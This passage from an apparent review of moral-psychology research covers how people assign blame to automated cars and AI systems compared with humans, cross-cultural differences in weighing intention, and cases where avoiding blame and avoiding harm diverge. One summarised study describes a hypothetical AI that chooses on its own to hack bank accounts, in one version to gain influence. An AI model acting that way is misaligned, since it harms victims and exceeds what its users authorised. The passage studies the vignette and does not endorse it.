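Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by changing the instructions to eight of the models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the average rate of inaction in both versions from 30% to 14%, but action in both versions rose from 6% to 14%. Asking the models to imagine the reversed situation raised the rate of inaction in both versions to 57%, even though considering another ending had reduced hindsight bias in people. They suspect that the order of the steps caused this increase, because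 the instruction made the models give a tentative answer first, and the models may have used their later reasoning only to defend it.

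## Whether people blame machines as they blame people

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged other people, such as Anna, Jenny, John and Ms Russel. Nearly all the drivers whose crashes have ended up in court were also human. A developer who needs labels for the Oak Street car could save a lot of work by reusing these judgments, but only if people hold a car to the same standard as a human driver.

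To test whether people blame machines as they blame people, researchers usually describe the same event to different groups and change only who or what was in control. Their results conflict. *The Blame Game* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues) found that people mostly blame an automated car more than a human driver for the same accident. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) found that people blame the human more when a human and a machine share control of a car. *Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no difference in blame between humans and machines that act independently. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) found that people considered a robot's act as wrong as a human's but blamed the robot somewhat less.

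| Study | Participants | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 206 | One driver, human or automated, in 18 versions of six road incidents | More blame for the automated driver in five of the six incidents, if there was an accident |
| Awad and Levine | 786 in the first of five studies | Two drivers sharing one car | Less blame for the machine when both erred, no reliable difference when only one did |
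| Meier and colleagues | 628 across three studies | A human and a machine acting independently | More blame for whichever broke a norm |
| Stuart and Kneer | 513 | An employee, a company or a robot that pollutes groundwater | Less blame for the robot, mainly when people fell ill |

### One driver

One incident in Zhang and colleagues' study is much like Oak Street. A vehicle is moving slowly past parked cars when a child runs out. It swerves and misses the child, then either hits nothing, hits a parked car, or hits a parked car and injures its passenger. Half of the British participants read that a human was driving, and the other half read that an autonomous system was. Everyone saw all three endings and rated how much the driver or system was to blame for the outcome.

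People blamed the automated system more than the human after accidents, except in one incident, but not after near misses. Averaged over all incidents and endings, the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.075). Blame also rose with the severity of the accident, although seeing two endings had led most people to blame Anna and Beth equally. This may be because the question was about blame for the outcome, not for the driving.

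The exception was an incident in which passengers crossed the road in front of a stopped bus. In that case, people blamed the human driver more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people expect machines to react faster than humans, but expect humans to be better at anticipating danger. A stopped bus warns a driver that someone may step out. In a follow-up experiment, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023, *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*) found that the reversal depended on how much easier the incident was for a human to foresee.

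On this account, people blame a driver for falling short of what they expect from that kind of driver. Not all the evidence supports this account. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Franklin and colleagues in which harder driving situations reduced blame equally for humans and automated cars. Zhang and colleagues reply that "difficulty" is too crude a measure because it combines things as different as poor visibility, heavy traffic and unfamiliar roads.

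The Oak Street case resembles both the child incident and the bus incident. The child appears suddenly from between two cars, but a line of cars outside a school is a warning, much like a stopped bus. If people excuse machines for missing such warnings, a developer who learns from their verdicts will work on the car's braking and neglect its approach speed. Yet engineers can easily program a car to slow down beside such a line, whatever the public expects.

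### Two drivers

Awad and Levine studied cars with a main driver and a backup driver whose job is to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver is safely on course until the backup driver swerves into a pedestrian. In others, the main driver is heading for a pedestrian and the backup driver fails to swerve, although swerving would have harmed nobody. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

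*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the average blame scores. In a car shared by a human and a machine, a backup driver that wrongly swerved scored 84 if it was the machine and 87 if it was the human. The main driver, who had done nothing wrong, scored under 20 in both cases. The table shows the averages when both drivers erred.

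| Main driver | Backup driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of backup driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

People's blame ratings for a machine were 11 to 15 points lower when its partner was a human than when its partner was another machine, although the machine had done the same thing. The human's rating hardly depended on the partner, so people did not simply shift the machine's blame to the human. They rated each driver on a separate scale and could blame one less without blaming the other more. In the second study, which included cars with only one driver, a lone human and a lone machine that failed to swerve each received a rating of 76.

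Awad and Levine worry that juries will go easy on manufacturers when a driver has also made a mistake, which would give manufacturers less reason to improve their cars. But the size of the effect is uncertain. The human scored about 17 points higher than the machine in the first two studies and 11 points higher in a later one that presented the crashes as newspaper reports. A repeat of that later study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans found a gap of only 2.6 points. The human scored higher each time, but a gap as small as the last one may have little effect on a jury.

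Meier and colleagues' results agree with Awad and Levine's when only one party errs. Their stories covered driving, medicine and the military, and people blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, human or not. In their third study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. Awad and Levine's machines may have received less blame when both they and a human erred because the backup driver was supposed to correct the main driver, whereas Meier and colleagues' agents acted independently. People may assume that a human remains in charge of a machine even when the machine is officially the supervisor.

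### Blaming the nearest human

The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes too much of the responsibility when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator similarly absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its maker.

Awad and Levine discuss two early crashes that may be examples. In 2016, neither Tesla's Autopilot nor the driver detected a white trailer against a bright sky, and the driver died. A rumour spread in the press that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but there turned out to be no evidence for it. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after both the car and its backup driver failed to brake in time. A prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal charges, while the press focused on how distracted the backup driver had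 been.

A distracted driver may deserve blame, so these crashes don't show that the blame was excessive. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people make allowances for what a driver is able to do. They recruited 250 people with driving licences. In their story, a car drives itself for a long time, meets a situation it can't handle, and tells the driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn fails, and the car crashes. Depending on the version, Robyn is paying full attention, looking for a podcast, thinking about dinner, reading the news or daydreaming about a holiday.

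Participants recognised that a distracted Robyn was less aware of the road and less able to take control. They still held Robyn mainly responsible, by a margin of more than 50 points out of 100 over both the car and its manufacturer. Participants who thought Robyn was less able to avoid the crash did not hold Robyn less responsible or the manufacturer more responsible. Whether Robyn had chosen to read the news or had drifted into a daydream also made no significant difference.

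This seems to contradict the Path Model, in which people blame an agent less for what it could not prevent. But what Robyn could have prevented depends on which moment an observer considers, as it did on Oak Street. Robyn could not take over in time once the alarm sounded, but could have left the podcasts alone before then. Many participants argued that Robyn had agreed to supervise the car and should have known that it might fail.

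Beckers and colleagues think this asks too much of drivers. People are bad at watching a machine they almost never have to correct, and even trained pilots find it hard to supervise an autopilot for long. The researchers did not tell participants this, so it is unclear whether knowing it would have changed their judgments. The argument is strongest for the driver who daydreams, because nobody decides to daydream and a manufacturer can predict that drivers will.

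In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues report four experiments in which people assigned more responsibility to a human who could in theory have taken control, even if that person had no time or ability to do so. A company could therefore shift blame towards passengers by fitting its cars with an override button, even if the button prevented no crashes.

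People also blame passengers who have no button to press. In Awad and Levine's second study, the person inside a fully automated car received a blame score of about 30 for a death that only the car could have prevented. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable*, found a reason for such judgments. People expected the occupants of driverless cars to foresee what might happen if they used one, though they did not think the occupants had more control over the driving.

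### Crashes that are not the car's fault

People can also blame an automated car that has broken no rule. If a van runs a red light and hits the car, an observer can easily imagine an alert driver who would have noticed the van and waited. Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, predicts that the public will judge the safety of automated cars by asking of each crash whether they would have avoided it themselves.

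Hindsight bias makes that test hard to pass, because the person imagining the drive already knows about the van. The test also leaves out crashes that an automated car avoided but a human would not have, since those never make the news. A fleet could injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still fail the test several times a year.

Koopman may well be right in his prediction about public opinion. But the test is useful for setting driving rules only if the imagined driver has no more information than the car had. An engineer could ask a hundred people to drive through a simulation of the junction without telling them about the van. If most of them wait at the green light, the engineer could use their driving to improve the car's. If most drive on and the van hits them, the car did no worse than they would have.

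### What people think the machine knew

Stuart and Kneer's experiment suggests that many people are willing to blame a machine even though it has no mind and blame, on Malle's account, depends heavily on what an agent knew and wanted. In their story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that can make its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or does not. Many local people become seriously ill if the season is dry, but nobody does if rain dilutes the fertiliser.

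Knowledge had by far the largest effect on judgments of wrongness and blame. Participants judged the robot's act as wrong as the employee's and were about equally willing to say that each had known about the pollution. Stuart and Kneer then offered other descriptions, such as that Jarvis merely "had information" about it. If participants were speaking loosely about the robot, they should have preferred the weaker description for it, but they did not. This is decent evidence that they meant what they said, though it does not show what they think a robot's knowledge consists of.

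Blame was less consistent. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. When the robot knew about the pollution, they also blamed it less if people fell ill than if nobody was harmed. Stuart and Kneer suspect that serious harm makes people look for a human to hold responsible, so they play down the robot's part. If so, an AI system that learned from people's blame might get milder criticism the more harm it did. But the result was only just significant (p = 0.047) and surprised the researchers, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

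The farm robot's results also conflict with a popular generalisation. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues argue that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this, since accidents raised blame for the automated driver more than for the human one. But a bad outcome lowered blame for the farm robot, and what the robot knew strongly affected how much people blamed it. The results may differ because the farm story names a company that the robot works for, so readers have somebody else to blame.

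Making a machine seem more human can also shield the company behind it from blame. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes an experiment about real incidents such as racist photo tagging. Some participants read descriptions that gave the AI a name, an age, a height and hobbies. People who thought the AI had a more human-like mind tended to blame it more, and when they had to divide the blame, they gave less of it to the company. Critics who regard blaming an AI as scapegoating have reason to worry, because giving a system a name and hobbies doesn't change how it works.

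### Who made the decision

Two studies from 2026 suggest that people consider how free the machine was to choose. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) presented about 160 people with a story about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user orders it to make money by hacking. In another, the user asks only for money, and the AI decides to hack. In a third, the AI also sets itself the goal of getting money, to increase its own influence.

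| Who chose what | Blame for the AI (0–100) | Blame for the user (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

The AI did the hacking in every version, but people blamed it much more when hacking was its own idea. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made almost no difference. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI instructed a human. People saw the human as more of a cause than the AI in the same role. Adding the AI's developer to the story made people see the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause of the harm.

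*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. In the scenario, a bank employee processes loan applications with either an AI or another human. Something goes wrong, such as discrimination against some applicants, and it is unclear which of the two made the mistake. Participants gave the employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility out of 100 when the partner was an AI. They did so even when they imagined being the employee themselves, though people usually prefer to shift responsibility onto others.

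Nyilasy and colleagues found that the effect depended on how autonomous participants thought the AI was. How much of a mind they thought it had did not explain the effect. If nobody says who made a decision, people seem to assume that the AI was following instructions and that the human could have overruled it. The two results are compatible because Carro and Lagnado told their participants that the AI had chosen to hack, so they did not need to assume who decided. The evidence on teams is limited, however, since all four studies concerned bank loans and none was preregistered.

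Leaving out who made a decision can therefore affect blame, just as leaving out a driver's precautions can. If a crash report does not mention whether the Oak Street car chose its own speed or followed a setting that an engineer had fixed, readers will rely on their own assumptions about machines.

### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

An American court cannot find an AI system at fault, because the law does not treat it as a person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how jurors might reassign the blame they would otherwise give the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the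 AI. They then learned that the AI could not bear any fault and divided the fault again among the other three.

In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first" and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another thought the AI could delete files only because the company's settings allowed it.

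Three participants divided the fault for the leaked manuscript identically at first, with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. They differed once they could no longer blame the AI:

| Participant | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share to the company. The second increased everyone else's share in proportion. The third gave the victim and the user more than a proportional increase and reduced the company's share. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share of the fault, the victim would receive $90,000 under the first division and $75,000 under the third.

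How often some of the AI's blame wrongly reached the user or the victim depends on what one thinks the jurors should have done. If the company should answer for everything its AI does, it happened in 73% of the 97 cases in which a participant had blamed the AI. If it is acceptable to increase everyone's share in proportion, the figure is 27%. There are good arguments for the stricter view, since employers generally have to pay for harm their employees do at work. Nguyen and colleagues mention these arguments but don't commit to them.

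Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Every participant had to answer again without it, so there was no comparison group to show how much people revise their answers when they are simply asked again. Still, the third participant assigned the victim 15 more points of blame in the second round, though the victim's conduct was the same. Anyone who surveys people about a crash has to decide whether to offer "the car" as an answer, and that decision can affect how much respondents blame the child.

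### Choosing a standard for the machine

A company that wants to know how the public will react to a crash should ask people about automated cars, because the public will be judging an automated car. Someone writing a speed rule needs to know how the car ought to drive, and neither the human standard nor the machine standard is a good guide to that.

Courts have applied the human standard for centuries, and other road users benefit if automated cars behave as people expect drivers to. But the standard allows for human weaknesses that a car may not share, such as slow reactions and tiredness. It may also assume human strengths. A driver can tell from a parent's wave that a child is about to cross, and if the car's software can't, the car needs to go more slowly than a driver would.

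The blame people assign to machines is a worse standard for machine conduct than the blame they assign to other people. It can depend on whether a human was sitting beside the machine, whether the machine had an override button and whether somebody had given it a name. None of these factors makes people near the machine any safer, and a company can change most of them cheaply.

People's judgments of what counts as a mistake seem to transfer much better from humans to machines. In Awad and Levine's first study, when only one driver erred, making the mistake raised a driver's rating by 64 points, while being human rather than a machine raised it by 2. Meier and colleagues also found that the mistake mattered more than whether a human or a machine made it. A rule-writer can therefore use these judgments to learn which conduct people object to, and ignore how they divide the blame for it.

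The mistakes in those stories were obvious, though, and driving 20 mph past a school is not an obvious mistake. A developer could check whether people judge an automated car as they judge a human driver here by showing the Oak Street approach to two groups and telling only one that the car is automated. If both groups want the car to slow to 15 mph, the developer can use that answer. If the group told about the automation would allow 20, the developer should ask why. Some may say that the car can brake sooner than a person, which engineers can test on a track. Others may say that a computer never gets distracted, which is true but does not help it see a child behind an SUV.

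## How blame varies across cultures

A company that trains its cars on American blame judgments may sell the same cars in Japan or Fiji. Psychologists have mostly studied how intention affects moral judgment in rich Western countries, where people readily excuse honest mistakes. It is less clear whether people everywhere do.

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested this with 322 people from ten societies on six continents. Two of the societies, Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa in rural Ukraine, were Western. The other eight were small-scale societies that live by foraging, herding or farming, including Himba herders in Namibia and the people of Yasawa, a Fijian island.

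### Ten societies and four violations

Participants heard stories about four kinds of violation: hitting someone, taking another person's bag, poisoning a village's water and eating a forbidden food. The researchers varied intention in two ways. Some stories stated whether the act was deliberate or accidental. For example, a man either stole the bag or mistook it for his own. Other stories didn't state the intention but gave the person a motive, such as seeing something expensive in the bag, or a reason not to act, such as seeing nothing of value.

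Each participant heard four stories, one for each violation, and rated how bad the act was, whether the person deserved punishment and what others would think of them. Barrett and colleagues did not ask about blame itself, but the three ratings rose and fell together, so blame may well have followed the same pattern.

Across all the societies, the odds of a harsher rating were about 5 times as high when the person acted deliberately or had a motive. This ratio was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only 1.5 for forbidden food, which was not quite statistically significant.

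Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Among the Himba and the Yasawans, it had no significant overall effect. In *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, Curtin, Barrett and colleagues re-analysed the data and measured the gap between ratings of high-intent and low-intent acts. The gap was 1.80 standard deviations in Storozhnitsa, 1.35 in Los Angeles, 0.85 among the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea and 0.08 in Yasawa.

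These figures come from small groups. *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, by McNamara, Willard and colleagues, reports that 66 of the participants were Yasawans, which leaves an average of 28 for each of the other societies. In a typical society, only about 14 people would have judged the high-intent version of any one violation. Also, nobody judged the deliberate and accidental versions of the same act side by side. Most people blamed Anna and Beth equally when they could compare them, so a comparison might have changed some of these answers too.

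Barrett and colleagues also asked what might excuse a man for hitting someone. People largely excused him if he was defending himself or needed to get past the other man to put out a fire. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa even approved of self-defence. They also made large allowances for a man with a history of mental illness, and for one who thought he was breaking up a fight when the others were only playing. Neither excuse made a difference in Yasawa. No society excused a man for sincerely believing in hitting weak people to toughen them up. Curtin and colleagues report that the researchers collected no data on excuses from the Himba, so these results cover nine societies.

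Barrett and colleagues conclude that people's reasons for acting play some role in moral judgment everywhere. They reject the stronger claim that people everywhere consider those reasons in most moral judgments, especially judgments about harm.

### Whether everyone answered the same question

In Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that ratings from such different societies can be compared. Words like "bad" and "punish" may not mean the same thing in each language, and participants may have understood the task differently. The Yasawans gave nearly every act the same mild rating, and Sperber suspects they thought the proper way to answer was to point to the middle of the scale. He also notes that the theft story is about strangers, while nearly all Yasawans know one another, and that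 earlier fieldwork found they consider it more acceptable to steal from tourist resorts than from fellow villagers.

Clark Barrett replied that differences in interpretation might explain "some, much, or all" of the variation. He defended the decision to collect comparable data first and look for explanations later. Experienced ethnographers had helped write the stories and check the translations. People who called an act very bad also tended to want it punished, as one would expect of a moral judgment. Thom Scott-Phillips, another commenter, objected that if Barrett granted this much about interpretation, he could not be confident that moral judgments themselves vary.

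Scott-Phillips seems right about the size of the differences. But the Yasawans can't have pointed to the middle of the scale every time, since they excused self-defence. They also distinguished between cases in a later, larger study.

### Why intention might count for less

In that study, McNamara and colleagues tested whether norms against speculating about other people's minds explain the Yasawans' answers. Such norms are common in the Pacific, where many people say that nobody can know what someone else is thinking. They compared 151 Yasawans with 561 North Americans and 219 Fijians of Indian descent. The Fijians of Indian descent value community highly, as the Yasawans do, but do not have these norms.

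The important comparison was between an accident, which does harm without a bad intention, and a failed attempt, which has a bad intention but does no harm. On a five-point scale, Yasawans rated the accident 0.20 points worse than the failed attempt. North Americans and Indo-Fijians rated the failed attempt worse, by 0.50 and 0.85 points respectively. Yasawans still took intention into account, since they rated deliberate harm as worse than either.

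In a second experiment, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students judged similar stories after listing either thoughts or actions that God would or would not want from them. Yasawans who had listed thoughts rated failed attempts 0.76 points worse than those who had listed actions, and almost a point more deserving of punishment. The exercise had no clear effect on the Canadians. A few minutes of preparation therefore changed how much weight Yasawans gave to intention, so it is hard to treat either set of answers as the Yasawan view. The questions a developer asks first could also affect the labels.

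In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) discuss another interpretation of these norms. The anthropologist Alan Rumsey found that when the Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea say minds are unknowable, they are mainly warning that people lie about their intentions. On this view, the Ku Waru think a great deal about other minds but distrust excuses. An engineer who refuses to take a company's word for what its car was "trying" to do has a similar attitude.

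Curtin and colleagues offer an explanation based on kinship. As Hugo Mercier suggests in Cognition and Culture's *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments*, intention should matter to people who are choosing whom to cooperate with, because someone who takes a bag by mistake is a better partner than a thief. Knowing people's intentions is less useful where family ties largely determine whom they work with. Judging only the outcome also avoids arguments about intentions, which can be dangerous in such societies. If a man from one clan kills a man from another, his own clan will call it an accident and the other will call it murder, with no neutral party to decide.

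Among the ten societies, intention counted for less where kinship was more intensive, as measured by practices such as cousin marriage and the presence of clans. This is only a correlation, and the sample is small. Curtin and colleagues also searched ethnographic records of 146 societies for strict liability. Of the 38 with enough information, 16 clearly had it, mostly for killings, but kinship did not significantly predict which societies had it.

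Barrett and Saxe argue against ranking whole cultures by how much they care about intention. In the ten-society data, the effect of intention varied about as much between kinds of violation as between societies. Many people in Madagascar believe that incest brings disaster even if the couple didn't know they were related, but they distinguish carefully between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and on purpose. Americans ignore intention in some cases too, such as speeding. American students assigned more liability for a truck hitting a cyclist when the trip was for business. The maker of the Oak Street car might therefore find that people in Los Angeles judge it mainly by the outcome.

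### Blaming machines in different countries

Blame for machines may vary between countries in other ways. The philosopher John Danaher predicts a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm done by a machine although nobody deserves it. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) looked for evidence of this gap in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Depending on the version, the pilot is an experienced human or an AI system that makes its own decisions.

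The 307 participants rated how wrong the bombing was and how morally responsible the pilot and the general were. In all three countries, they held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, and held the general more responsible if he had sent the AI rather than the human.

| Country | Participants | Reduction in the pilot's responsibility if it was an AI (d) | Increase in the general's responsibility if the pilot was an AI (d) |
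|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

People's judgments of how wrong the bombing was did not differ significantly between a human pilot and an AI pilot, and neither did the average responsibility they assigned to the pilot and the general. People apparently wanted to hold someone responsible either way, as Danaher's argument requires. But Kneer and Christen did not ask about punishment, so their evidence for a wish to punish is indirect.

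They emphasise how similar the results were across the three countries. The effect on the pilot's responsibility was nearly twice as large in Germany as in the United States, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.088). With about 50 people per version in each country, the study could easily have missed a real difference. All three countries are also rich, industrialised democracies, and the bombing was deliberate, whereas the sharpest disagreements in the ten-society study were about accidents.

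*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* compares four countries. Participants judged Robin, who publishes a blog post full of harmful disinformation, written with or without a language model. How Robin produced the post significantly affected blame in Britain and China, though only just in China, but not in the United States or Singapore. This is weak evidence of a cultural difference. Participants in Singapore saw no version without a language model, and an effect that is significant in one country but not another may be about the same size in both.

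The Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, collected about 40 million decisions about whom an automated car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Participants came from 233 countries and territories, and the researchers sorted countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters with different preferences. These are preferences between outcomes, so they don't show how much people would blame the car afterwards.

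### When an average matches nobody

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people to rate blame from 0 to 10 in three cases. One man takes a stranger's bag by mistake, another tries to steal a bag but picks up his own, and a third steals one. Half of the raters come from a group that cares mostly about intention, and half from a group that cares mostly about what happened. For simplicity, everyone in a group gives the same answer.

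| Raters | Mistake | Failed theft | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention group | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Outcome group | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The average label for the mistake is 4, which nobody chose. A machine trained on that average would seem too harsh to one group and too lenient to the other. It would also learn to rate the mistake and the failed theft as equally bad, though neither group thinks they are.

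The labels also depend on whom the developer recruits. If 800 of the raters come from the intention group, the mistake scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.2 and the failed theft scores 5.2. If 800 come from the outcome group, the scores are 5.8 and 2.8, so the ranking reverses even though each group's judgments stay the same. Real groups are less uniform, but Yasawans and North Americans did rank accidents and failed attempts in opposite orders.

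Averaging works better when the midpoint is an acceptable compromise. If one group wants cars to pass a school at 14 mph and another wants 16, both can probably accept 15.

Local rules avoid the problem of a label that suits nobody, and self-driving cars already follow local traffic law. But local norms can be unjust, and it is hard to decide what counts as local. Yasawans and Indo-Fijians live under the same government but ranked accidents and failed attempts differently, so a single setting for Fiji would misrepresent at least one of them. A language model may not even have information about which country its user is in.

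A developer could instead use only the points that groups share. Evidence from nine societies suggests that a machine could safely learn that self-defence and emergencies excuse some harm, and that a sincere belief that hitting people is acceptable does not. But this list is short, and it leaves out honest mistakes, which matter more to a car designer than fights do. It is probably most practical to apply the shared points everywhere and use local rules for the rest, as long as someone checks whether the local rules are defensible.

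### Disagreements about facts and about norms

Before choosing between these options, a developer should find out what the groups disagree about. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who depend on scarce water may consider it dangerous to put anything into a shared supply. They would then blame a man who accidentally poisoned a well for taking an obvious risk. Someone in Los Angeles might agree that people who take obvious risks deserve blame, but excuse him because the risk seems small to them.

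That is a disagreement about facts, and it is compatible with a single ground truth. Both groups can accept the rule that people should take more care where the danger is greater, even if it requires different conduct in different places. Some of the Yasawans' severity may also have come from doubt about the facts. On average, they rated the accidents in McNamara and colleagues' stories as neither deliberate nor accidental, though the stories made the person's state of mind explicit. People who doubt that something was an accident may still accept accidents as an excuse.

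People may also seem to disagree about norms because they are judging for different purposes. Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, village courts largely ignore intention when they arrange compensation for accidents and first offences, but they send serious or repeat offenders to formal courts, which require evidence of intent. A developer can avoid this confusion by asking people about compensation and blame separately.

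Two groups disagree about norms if they accept the same facts and answer the same question but still differ over whether an honest mistake is an excuse. This kind of disagreement undermines a single ground truth based on people's judgments, because the ratings don't show which group is right. Someone who believes in moral facts can say that one group is mistaken, but needs an argument to show which one.

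A developer can test for this by giving raters in two cities the same description of the Oak Street approach, including how often children step out from between stopped cars there, and asking how fast a car should go. If their answers converge, the raters had disagreed about the danger, which the developer can measure in each city. If raters in one city still want 10 mph and those in the other accept 20 because they expect parents to keep children off the road, better data on children will not settle the disagreement, and the developer will have to decide whose norm the car follows.

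## When avoiding blame and avoiding harm require different choices

A developer could settle whose norms a car should follow and still build a dangerous car. Suppose everyone in a city agrees on how much blame each kind of crash deserves. A car with a blame-minimising policy does whatever will attract the least blame, while a car with a harm-minimising policy does whatever will lead to the least injury. The two cars will often do the same thing, because people blame drivers for hurting others, but they will sometimes differ, because people don't blame drivers equally for equal injuries.

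### Expected harm and expected blame

A simple model shows when the two policies diverge. It is an illustration, not a finding from any study. For each choice, list the kinds of harm that might follow, and add them up like this:

expected harm = sum of (probability × severity)

Expected blame uses the same probabilities but replaces severity with two other quantities, which are the chance that somebody notices the harm and traces it to the agent, and the blame people assign if they do:

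expected blame = sum of (probability × chance of tracing × blame if traced)

Suppose the chance that a harm is traced, multiplied by the resulting blame, is always proportional to the harm's severity, so that a harm twice as bad attracts twice as much blame on average. Expected blame is then expected harm multiplied by a constant, and the two policies rank every choice in the same order. This holds whether people are harsh or lenient overall. It also holds if they blame the Oak Street car but not the Elm Street one, since luck averages out over many drives. The policies diverge only if some harms attract more blame on average than others that are equally bad.

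Omission bias has this effect. In an invented example, a fleet meets 1,000 cases like the earlier one, in which a car waiting at the kerb could pull out to shield a child from a van. Pulling out every time seriously injures one van driver, while staying put every time allows five children to suffer equally serious injuries. Blame per injury is an average on a scale from 0 to 1, and injuries that nobody traces to the car count as 0.

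| Policy | Injuries per 1,000 cases | Average blame per injury | Expected blame per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Stay at the kerb | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Staying at the kerb minimises blame but leads to five times as many injuries as pulling out. It would still minimise blame unless it allowed more than nine injuries for each one that pulling out caused.

This result would reverse if the blame for each child's injury exceeded 0.18, a fifth of the blame for the van driver's, even if people kept some omission bias. Suppose the blame per child is 0.1 because the public learns of the car's part in one case in five and then assigns blame of 0.5. If the company had to publish its logs and the public learned of two cases in five, the average would rise to 0.2 and the total for the children to 1.0. Pulling out would then attract less blame than staying in lane, without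 any change in people's views on omissions.

The model leaves out a lot. For example, it assumes that an agent cares only about average blame, but a company may fear one scandal more than a hundred small complaints. The model also doesn't show whether people actually accept more harm to avoid blame, though professions in which mistakes have serious consequences provide some evidence on this.

### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

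Defensive medicine is care that doctors choose to protect themselves from lawsuits rather than because they think it best for the patient. It often involves doing more. In another invented example, a doctor sees 10,000 patients with headaches. If the doctor scans none of them, one will die from a bleed that nobody finds in time, and there is an 80% chance that the family will trace the death to the missing scan. If the doctor scans them all, the radiation will cause two fatal cancers decades later, each with a 1% chance of being traced to the scan. If each traced death counts as 1 unit of blame, the expected blame is 0.8 for scanning nobody and 0.02 for scanning everybody. The doctor would therefore minimise blame by acting, even though scanning everybody doubles the number of deaths.

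*C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018), a study of public managers, cites a survey in which 93% of US doctors reported practising defensively in some form. But such a survey cannot show how much care would change without the threat of lawsuits, or whether patients would be worse off.

The US military's health system nearly provides that test. Active-duty service members cannot sue for malpractice when military doctors treat them on a base. Their dependants can sue, and so can service members treated at civilian hospitals. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) first compared service members treated on and off base. Because military and civilian hospitals also differ in other ways, the researchers then subtracted the on-base versus off-base difference for patients who can sue in either place. What remains should be the effect of immunity from lawsuits.

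Frakes and Gruber also used the closure of some base hospitals, which pushed service members towards civilian hospitals where they could sue. They report in their appendix that treatment of active-duty patients in the affected areas became 3 to 4% more intensive relative to that of other patients.

Frakes and Gruber estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduces spending on hospital inpatients by about 5%. According to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the study, patients who couldn't sue had 22% less diagnostic testing. The study found no measurable harm to patients' health. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence suggestive, and there are reasons for caution. Military doctors are more likely than others to be on a salary, so they may have less to gain from ordering tests, and service members are healthier than most people. Only about one patient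 in 200 in the data died within 90 days, so any benefit from better care would be hard to detect in the death rate.

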